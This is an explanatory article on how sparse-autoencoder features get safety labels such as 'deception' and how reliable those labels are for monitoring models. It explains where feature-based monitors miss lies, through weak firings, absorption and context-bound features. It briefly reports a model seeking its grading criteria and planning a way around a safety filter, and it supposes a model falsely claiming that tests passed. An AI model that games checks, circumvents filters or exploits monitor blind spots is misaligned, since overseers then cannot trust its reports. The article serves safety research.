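# Mislabelled safety features in sparse autoencoders: what top-activating examples show and what they miss

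## What a safety label on a dictionary feature claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can understand. They call each part a feature and the whole set a dictionary. A dictionary can hold millions of features, and they come out of training unlabelled. People or language models add the labels afterwards, mostly by reading the text that activates each feature most strongly.

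Many features have harmless names, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script". Others are called "treacherous turns", "secrecy" or "biological weapons", and developers have begun to use features with names like these to monitor models for misconduct. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes a search of transcripts from the model's training for features tied to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. In this kind of monitoring, a feature with the wrong name causes false alarms or, worse, fails to flag misconduct.

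### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through the layers of the network. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so that later layers can use it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the idea of this running sum as a "residual stream". The numbers in the stream at a given layer are the model's activations there. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced in detail how the models write information into a small part of the residual stream and how later layers read it out.

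A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its output is a single number. Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, that a reader learns little from a list of active neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same layer can also contain neurons that are not polysemantic.

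The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and since only a few concepts are present at any one token, they seldom interfere with each other. Each neuron therefore contributes to many directions.

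Superposition may not be the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes mixed without it. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training favors the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

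### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a bet that the directions exist and that a simple network can find them. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The product $w_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points the same way as $w_i$, and a negative $b_i$ acts as a threshold. With $b_i = -2$, a product of 3 gives the feature an activation of 1, while a product of 1.5 leaves it at zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero.

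The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in $x$, and recovering so many values from so few would be hopeless if most of them were not zero. Training therefore has to enforce the zeros. It adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over a very large number of tokens,

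$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The sum penalises activation, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and this drives most features to zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen its directions to rebuild the same vector with almost no penalty.

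Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied these formulas to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still gives nearly the same ones. Newer variants mostly change how activations are set to zero. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, keeps the 64 largest of 2,048 activations and sets the rest to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned cut-off to zero. Google DeepMind (2025) offers the collection to safety researchers for auditing and debugging.

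The loss rewards faithful reconstruction from few features and has no term for meaning. Such features often make sense to people too, as researchers hope. Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen features considerably easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Bricken and colleagues had reasoned that the squared-error loss would spare SAEs the pressure towards mixing meanings shown in their four-context example. However, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reports that the SAEs that do best on sparsity and reconstruction are "routinely polysemantic". A feature may therefore mix meanings through no fault of whoever named it.

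### How a feature gets its name

A trained SAE produces numbered directions, called features. To name a feature, a researcher runs a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, records how strongly the feature fires at each token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. The researcher then reads the top 20 or so, with the tokens that activated the feature highlighted, and writes down what the passages have in common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same method with top-activating images and calls the result correlated evidence.

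Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers interested in one concept search for features related to it. Templeton and colleagues mostly gave the model a few prompts about the concept and inspected the features that activated most strongly. These often responded to punctuation or particular words, so the team kept features that were active on a set of related prompts and inactive on contrasting ones. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts; in one case, it was asked for examples of AIs pretending to be good. Labels written by a language model helped the team quickly see what each candidate feature might represent.

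This is a sensible way to search, but it affects how far a safety label can be trusted. A researcher looking for a deception feature picks, from a very large pool, one whose top examples look like deception. Because the researcher chose the feature for those examples, a good match in the top 20 isn't independent evidence that the label is right.

The ranking includes only passages on which the feature fired, so it can never show a deceitful passage on which the feature did not fire. It also favours the strongest activations, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a feature is not the same as its highest-activating examples.

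Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections of web pages, forum threads, subtitles and similar text. Neither the examples nor the SAEs' training data included any of the chat-formatted exchanges between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. The evidence behind a label such as "secrecy" therefore consists of people writing about secrecy and includes none of the model's own conduct.

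### The safety features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Safety labels on dictionary features largely began with "Scaling Monosemanticity", which Anthropic published in May 2024. Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

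The dictionaries' coverage was still incomplete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Concepts about dishonesty presumably split in the same way. Templeton and colleagues worry that some results might change if fine-grained concepts about dishonesty were divided among features differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

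The features they singled out included ones for unsafe code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, biding time, and "treacherous turns". The last phrase comes from writing on AI risk, where it means the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak turns on its makers. The study's main text shows a few top examples for each feature, and an appendix describes many of the same features again in text written mostly by Claude.

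| Feature | Name in the main text | Description in the appendix | What the printed top examples contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | A company takeover, a platform that adds adverts once it dominates, a prosecutor who may go back on a deal |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Biding time, laying low, or pretending until the right moment (shortened) | Film-style dialogue about revenge, humiliation and waiting armies |
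| 34M/25499719 | Developing biological weapons | Discussion of the threat of biological weapons | General prose on anthrax and on why such agents are hard to detect |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy / "yeah me too" | Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience | Dialogue in which one speaker shares the other's situation, down to wearing braces |

None of the printed passages for "treacherous turns" is about an AI. In each, someone gains an advantage and then drops a pretence, which the appendix description captures well. The name in the main text fits loosely, but it also implies a theory of AI risk that is absent from the passages. The two labels for the biological weapons feature differ less, but the difference matters more. "Developing" such weapons is something a person or a model might do, whereas "discussion of the threat" is a subject, and the printed passages support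 only the subject. The main text presents the empathy feature under sycophancy and the appendix lists it under "Deception and social manipulation", which is hard to reconcile with a passage in which two people compare braces.

Scaling Monosemanticity is more careful about what its labels claim than some later uses of them. It warns against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal should have a feature for betrayal, and would predict such stories less accurately without one. The paper also states that the features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that it has not shown this for any of them.

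An experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows how easily a label could mislead. They asked Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as how it felt, and filtered out features that also fired on a question about the weather. One of the remaining features was for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They note that the model may draw on a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its training made it harmless, so the label alone is not evidence that the model plans to do harm.

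### Three claims in one word

Someone who labels a feature "deception" and uses that label to judge a model is making at least three claims: that the feature fires when deception is present and only then, that the deception is the model's own conduct and not just the topic of the text, and that the feature helps produce that conduct. Any of these can be false on its own, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

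Two rates measure whether a feature fires in the right places. Specificity is the share of its firings in which the concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of cases of the concept on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues could measure both for a feature they called "Arabic script", because Arabic characters can be identified from their Unicode values. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That specificity is high for such a rare script, though it varied with how strongly the feature fired. The feature's sensitivity was less impressive. For example, it missed the common prefix "al-", on which a different feature fired.

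No character table exists for deception, and Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure sensitivity for abstract features at all. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ widely. Suppose a model lies once in a thousand answers, and a feature fires on 90% of its lies and 1% of its honest answers. In 100,000 answers, the feature will fire on 90 of the 100 lies and on 999 honest answers, so its specificity is about 8% (90 of 1,089).

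A feature is polysemantic, as a neuron can be, when it fires in places its label doesn't cover because it responds to two or more unrelated things. Suppose the 20 strongest examples of a "deception" feature all come from fraud trials, but further down the ranking it fires on knitting patterns. The label describes only one of the two things the feature responds to, and a monitor built on it will eventually flag a model as deceptive when the model is writing about knitting.

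The claim about the model's own conduct deserves more attention than it gets. For each feature they studied closely, Bricken and colleagues set out to show specificity, sensitivity and a fitting effect on the output, and also that the feature matched no single neuron and recurred in a second model. The Claude 3 Sonnet study kept specificity and the effect on behaviour. Neither set of criteria covers whose conduct the feature tracks. This doesn't matter for Arabic script, since the text is in Arabic whoever wrote it, but it is central for deception. A feature is context-bound if it tracks a concept only in certain wording, genres or settings. A hypothetical "deception" feature of this kind might fire whenever a spy in a thriller lies to his wife, so that all its top examples look right, yet stay at zero when the model, working on a programming task, reports that all tests have passed without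 having run them.

When monitoring Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature reached the 99th percentile of its usual range, had Claude sort them into clusters, and discarded the clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character acts on it. Some of the remaining transcripts were of interest. For example, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria by which its work would be graded. Even in cases like this, a feature's label can overstate what the feature tracks. When the model planned a way around a block imposed by a safety filter, features for secrecy and policy violation fired, but Anthropic concluded that they tracked the circumvention and not any belief by the model that circumvention was wrong.

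The last claim is that the feature contributes to the behaviour. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them, so in theory a feature could reflect a regularity in the data that the model doesn't use. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing their top examples, noting that a feature could respond consistently to something "and then have no function". Such a feature is causally inert. For example, an inert feature might fire each time a model gives a false account of its own work. If a researcher set it to zero and asked again, the model would give the same false account, because no later layer uses that direction.

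To find out how a feature affects a model's output, a researcher has to change the feature while the model runs, which is called steering. In the 2024 study, steering many of the safety features mostly produced the behaviour their names suggest, but at activations well beyond those the features reach on their own. The results of the Mythos Preview experiments were less consistent, and turning up a feature for a forbidden action often made the action rarer.

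Whether a feature has to influence the model depends on how the feature is used. A monitor can work well with a feature that has no effect on the model, provided that the feature fires on the model's own lies and on little else. Switching the feature off can make the model honest only if the feature helps cause those lies.

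## What the strongest examples leave out

A feature may fire thousands of times in a text sample, but the top 20 examples include only its strongest activations. Features often respond to different things at different strengths, and in those cases a label based on the top examples describes only a small part of what the feature responds to.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a feature labelled "deception" fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, so the top 20 examples are 0.2% of its firings. The table splits the firings, ranked by activation, into ten groups of 1,000 and shows how often deception is actually present in each. The two right-hand columns show the results for a monitor that flags every firing from the strongest down to the bottom of that group.

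| Group of firings | Specificity in the group | Specificity of everything flagged | Share of deceptive firings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 95% | 95% | 22% |
| 2nd | 85% | 90% | 42% |
| 3rd | 70% | 83% | 59% |
| 4th | 55% | 76% | 72% |
| 5th | 40% | 69% | 81% |
| 6th | 30% | 63% | 88% |
| 7th | 20% | 56% | 93% |
| 8th | 15% | 51% | 96% |
| 9th | 10% | 47% | 99% |
| Lowest tenth | 5% | 42.5% | 100% |

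Deception is present in 4,250 of the 10,000 firings, an average specificity of 42.5%, so the label is wrong for most of them. Strong firings should arguably count for more. If each firing in the strongest tenth has a weight of 10, each in the next tenth a weight of 9, and so on down to 1, the weighted specificity is 3,200 / 55, or 58.2%.

The top 20 examples would still all look correct. Even the highest tenth of activations contains 50 wrong firings, but these are probably near the bottom of that group, because specificity falls steadily as activation falls. Reading the top 200 instead would barely help, because they are all in the highest tenth too.

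Activation-range sampling also uses 200 firings, but a researcher draws them at random, 20 from each tenth, and on average finds deception in 19, 17, 14, 11, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them. The total is 85 out of 200, or 42.5%, and chance would move that by about five percentage points either way. The figure for a single tenth is much less precise, since 8 out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 20% to 60%, but the downward slope would be hard to miss.

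### The BERT illusion

The worry about top examples is older than sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and at first seemed to find many. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer produces a list of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron.

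The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, and those from novels were about someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any one of these sets would have justified a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

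To find out whether this neuron was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The readers didn't know whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

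They also ranked sentences along random directions in activation space, which there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use. Both readers found a pattern in 82% of those sets. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but if these numbers hold, a clear theme in the top ten sentences is almost no evidence that the model uses the direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each text source covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along it in another. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic. Third, the readers differed in how many patterns they recorded. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another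 recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

A few unusual sentences accounted for much of the illusion, but not all of it. The most outlying 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all the top-ten places, yet the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

The same study also includes an early attempt to examine the whole activation range. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, but looking at only one source makes them seem far more common than they are.

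Not all of this applies to SAE features. A BERT neuron has an activation for every sentence, so there are always ten top examples, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. SAE directions also differ from random directions because training selects them for being useful in reconstruction. The dependence on text source is harder to dismiss. The top examples for Claude 3 Sonnet's safety-labelled features included no chats with the model, so nobody can tell from them whether a "secrecy" feature would have a different theme in the model's own transcripts.

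### Specificity by activation level in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues graded four features across their range of activation strengths: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each one, they took about 1,000 firings, used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well the text matched the label, and checked some of the scores by hand.

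The strongest activations all matched their features' labels well, but weaker ones matched less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use in mechanical parts, which could be seen as loosely related to tunnels.

The researchers picked these features because their meanings were straightforward, and none was a safety feature. Seeing a decline even in these easy cases suggests that it is at least as common in features for deception or secrecy, though the experiment doesn't show how steep it would be there.

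Researchers have proposed several reasons for the decline, and the right one determines how a monitor should treat weak firings. Activation may measure the model's confidence that a concept is present, in which case a weak firing of a "deception" feature means "possibly deception" and is worth keeping. The feature may also respond weakly to related ideas, so that a deception feature would fire a little on poker, surprise parties and spy novels. Weak firings may instead be noise caused by interference between overlapping directions. Or the label may be slightly wrong at every strength, with the error visible only at weaker activations, in which case the weak firings are the most informative.

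### Do weak firings matter?

Templeton and colleagues were not too worried about very weak activations. Rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making reconstruction much worse, and the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does.

Later work on neurons gives this reply some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Goodfire, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the model's neurons sit in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

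That figure is for one model, and the result is weaker in others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which does not use mixture-of-experts layers, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. The number of neurons kept per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. Strong activations still contribute most to these models' output, but the share that can safely be removed is much smaller than 92%.

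Both experiments concern neurons, not SAE features. They also measure average loss, which can hide large effects on rare tokens. If a model's loss averages 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If removing weak activations added 10 to the loss on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.001. That rise would go unnoticed, even if those tokens determined whether the model's answer was deceptive.

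Another, simpler objection to the reply is that a weak activation can give a monitor good evidence of a lie even if it has no effect on the lie.

Whether a monitor should ignore the weak range therefore depends on what it is for. In the worked example, a monitor that flags only the highest tenth is right 95% of the time. This works well if its purpose is to give human reviewers a short list of probable cases and other checks cover the rest. Anthropic's search of the Claude Mythos Preview transcripts was of this kind.

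The same threshold catches only 22% of the deceptive firings. The monitor may catch a larger share of lies, because a lie usually runs over many tokens and one strong firing is enough to flag it. If a lie produced 20 firings and each had an independent 22% chance of passing the threshold, the monitor would catch it more than 99% of the time. The actual rate is probably lower, because firings in one passage are not independent. If the passage is a poor match for the feature, the feature is likely to fire weakly all the way through it.

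A high threshold is much less suitable for a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument may conclude that the model was not deceptive because the "deception" feature never passed the threshold in testing. That conclusion is sound only if no firings below the threshold are deceptive, but in the worked example 78% of deceptive firings are below it. The risk is greater if the feature is context-bound, because the model's own lies may all fall in the weak range.

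Lowering the threshold catches those cases but also lets in a lot of noise. A monitor that sums activations over a long transcript picks up the same noise, even with no threshold. With the weights used above, the lower half of the range supplies 27% of the total activation (15 / 55), and only a fifth of that is on deception.

### Cases on which the feature stays silent

Sampling across the activation range covers only tokens on which the feature fires. In the worked example, the feature doesn't fire on 9.99 million tokens, and some of those may be deceptive too. If 4,250 of them are, the feature's sensitivity is 50%, and the 95% threshold catches 11% of all deceptive tokens. Only about one in 2,350 of the tokens on which the feature doesn't fire would then be deceptive, so a researcher reading them at random would have to check about 47,000 to find 20.

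Feature splitting is one cause of such misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for an SAE feature that fires on words beginning with L and found two, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L", each missing the words the other covers. This split is fairly harmless, since each feature's top examples show that it fires on only one case, and a researcher can use the two together.

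Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, for the word "short", fires instead and also carries the information about the first letter. Someone reading only the first feature's top examples could easily conclude that it tracks the letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. If two features fire on the word "short", the penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. If the "short" feature's direction is instead the sum of both, it has length $\sqrt{2}$ and can rebuild the same vector alone, at a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the version in which the "begins with S" feature doesn't fire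 on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss when one concept occurs only if another does. They also trained an SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

In the real model, researchers switched off features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of it that points towards "begins with S", the effect disappeared. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information.

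First letters make a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. Deception is less clear-cut, but parts of it have the same structure. Every phishing email is deceptive, so an SAE with a phishing feature could reduce its penalty by not activating the "deception" feature on phishing. The top examples of "deception" would look as good as before. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on single features when a user needs to know that a feature fully tracks deceptive behaviour.

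In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to measure misses for thousands of features at once. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fired, 10 of them from its strongest activations, and had a language model write 10 new passages of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages on which it fired. They did not use written descriptions of the features because a bad description would produce the same low score as an insensitive feature.

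In an SAE with a million features, trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, 1,347 of the features Tian and colleagues tested had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Most of these had a sensitivity above 0.5, but 82 did not, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call this "many", which overstates 6%, but someone who relies on a single feature cannot tell from its top examples whether it is one of the 82. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

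Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This fits the results on absorption, and it complicates safety work, which needs large dictionaries to find rare concepts.

These averages probably give too favourable a picture. The method leaves out features that fire fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that stop firing when the researchers shorten the passage. In the million-feature SAE, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features remained. A feature that needs a long context to detect a lie might well be excluded.

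Tian and colleagues measure a feature's sensitivity to text that resembles its known examples. Suppose all the examples of a "deception" feature are film dialogue about revenge. The language model that writes the test text will produce more dialogue like this. The feature will fire on it and its sensitivity will be close to 1, even if the feature misses every lie that an AI model tells about its own work.

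### The dispute over polysemanticity

All this assumes that firings outside the label are mistakes. A recent dispute over how much polysemanticity in neurons comes from superposition casts some doubt on that assumption. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives examples of polysemanticity that have other causes. Earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had described a small artificial network in which superposition produces polysemantic neurons, and much of the field assumed that the same thing happens in real models.

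In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known cases, some of which he had helped to find in the image model InceptionV1. He now holds that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

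The essay also includes a preliminary count for the language model Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata adds in a footnote that these numbers depend on how far down the activation range one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. This count is central to the dispute, and like a safety label, it depends on how much of the activation range one examines.

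Other researchers disagree about how much the essay establishes. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

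Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some independent support. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about who wrote a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

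If Cammarata is right, and if the same holds for SAE features, many of the 5,750 wrong firings in the worked example would be related to one idea, and the remedy would be a better description of the feature. The specificity for "deception" would still be 42.5%, and the connection between poker and fraud would not make a monitor that flags poker bluffs any more useful.

The dispute could also make SAEs less necessary. Researchers who read neurons directly avoid absorption, which comes from the SAE's sparsity penalty. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that neurons were generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

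The choice of text is a problem for neurons too, and the BERT illusion was originally about neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire drew its conclusions from and suggests adding nonsense, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and malicious prompts. Malicious prompts matter most for a safety label, and ordinary web text contains few of them.

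### A sampling procedure

Someone who wants to check a safety label can combine these methods. The numbers below suit one feature and a few days of reading.

1. **Define the concept before looking at any examples.** For "deception", decide whether fiction counts, whether an honest mistake counts, and whether the speaker has to be the model.
2. **Collect at least three kinds of text and keep them apart.** One should be the kind that the monitor will read, such as transcripts of the model at work. Include some malicious prompts. If the feature has a different theme in each collection, the label holds for one of them at most.
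3. **Record every firing and divide the firings into tenths by activation.** Draw 20 at random from each tenth, with no more than one from any passage. If most activations are close to zero, tenths will say little about the strong end, so take a second sample at equal steps between zero and the maximum.
4. **Hide the activations from the readers.** Mix in some passages on which the feature did not fire, and have two people judge each passage separately. A language model can do the bulk of the judging if a person checks part of it. Any model that writes the label should see examples from the whole range as well.
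5. **Report specificity for each tenth, together with the plain and weighted averages.** Give the margins of error. Even if all 20 examples from a tenth are correct, the true specificity there could be as low as 86%.
6. **Look for misses with examples that the feature had no part in choosing.** Collect 100 or more cases of the concept from other sources, including staged ones and text that someone wrote to break the label, and count how many activate the feature. For each miss, see which other features fired. A more specific one, such as "phishing", points to splitting or absorption.
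7. **Choose a threshold from the results and test it on new text.** State the share of known cases that it misses. If the weak firings have a theme of their own, rewrite the label to include it and repeat the count.

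## How automated descriptions are written and scored

Checking a single label by hand can take days, so language models write and grade most of the labels in public feature browsers. A researcher who searches a browser for "deception" is searching these automated descriptions.

### From activations to a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method by having OpenAI's GPT-4 describe neurons in the older GPT-2. They tested each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged in its announcement, which has the same title, that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

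Other researchers adapted the method to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline, first released in 2024, that works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
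3. Mark the activating tokens, list their strengths after each passage, and ask a language model (the explainer) for a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model (the scorer) that cannot see the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature fires.

The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that using its pipeline and an open model to write descriptions of 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

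The prompt allows the explainer to leave out uninformative examples, so its description of a safety feature can easily omit a few odd firings. The passages are also very short, so they may not include the context needed to recognise a lie. "All the tests passed" is a lie only if the tests failed, and the evidence for that may be thousands of tokens earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on long contexts.

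Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, lists two automated descriptions of one feature in GPT-2 small. The one from GPT-3.5 Turbo is "terms related to deception or misinformation", and the one from GPT-4o mini is "references to misleading information or statements". Both fit the tokens that the feature makes GPT-2 small more likely to write next, which include "misleading", "misled" and "deceive".

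Both descriptions name a topic, so they match the sentence "Regulators fined the company for its misleading statements" even if that sentence is true. They don't match a model's false report that all the tests passed, because the report doesn't refer to anything misleading. The browser's text sample for this feature comes from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so it contains no lies told by GPT-2. The agreement between the two explainers is weak additional evidence, since they were describing the same feature and probably saw similar passages.

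### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, in which the scorer predicts the activation at every token. Suppose the description is "deception" and one test passage reads "She lied about the missing money":

| | She | lied | about | the | missing | money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

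The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows. With $a_i$ for the actual values, $p_i$ for the predicted ones, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ for their averages (both 2 here), it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}} = \frac{56}{\sqrt{56 \times 80}} \approx 0.84$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. A real test uses many more tokens.

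Detection is an easier task, in which the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. If five of ten passages activate the feature, a scorer that accepts four of those five and one of the others is right 80% of the time. Many studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that the scorer rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. With five of each there are 25 pairs, so ordering 22 of them correctly gives an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

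In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the passage above, marks on "lied" and "about" are correct, and marks on "the" and "money" are not. If the scorer judges seven of ten passages correctly, the score is 70%.

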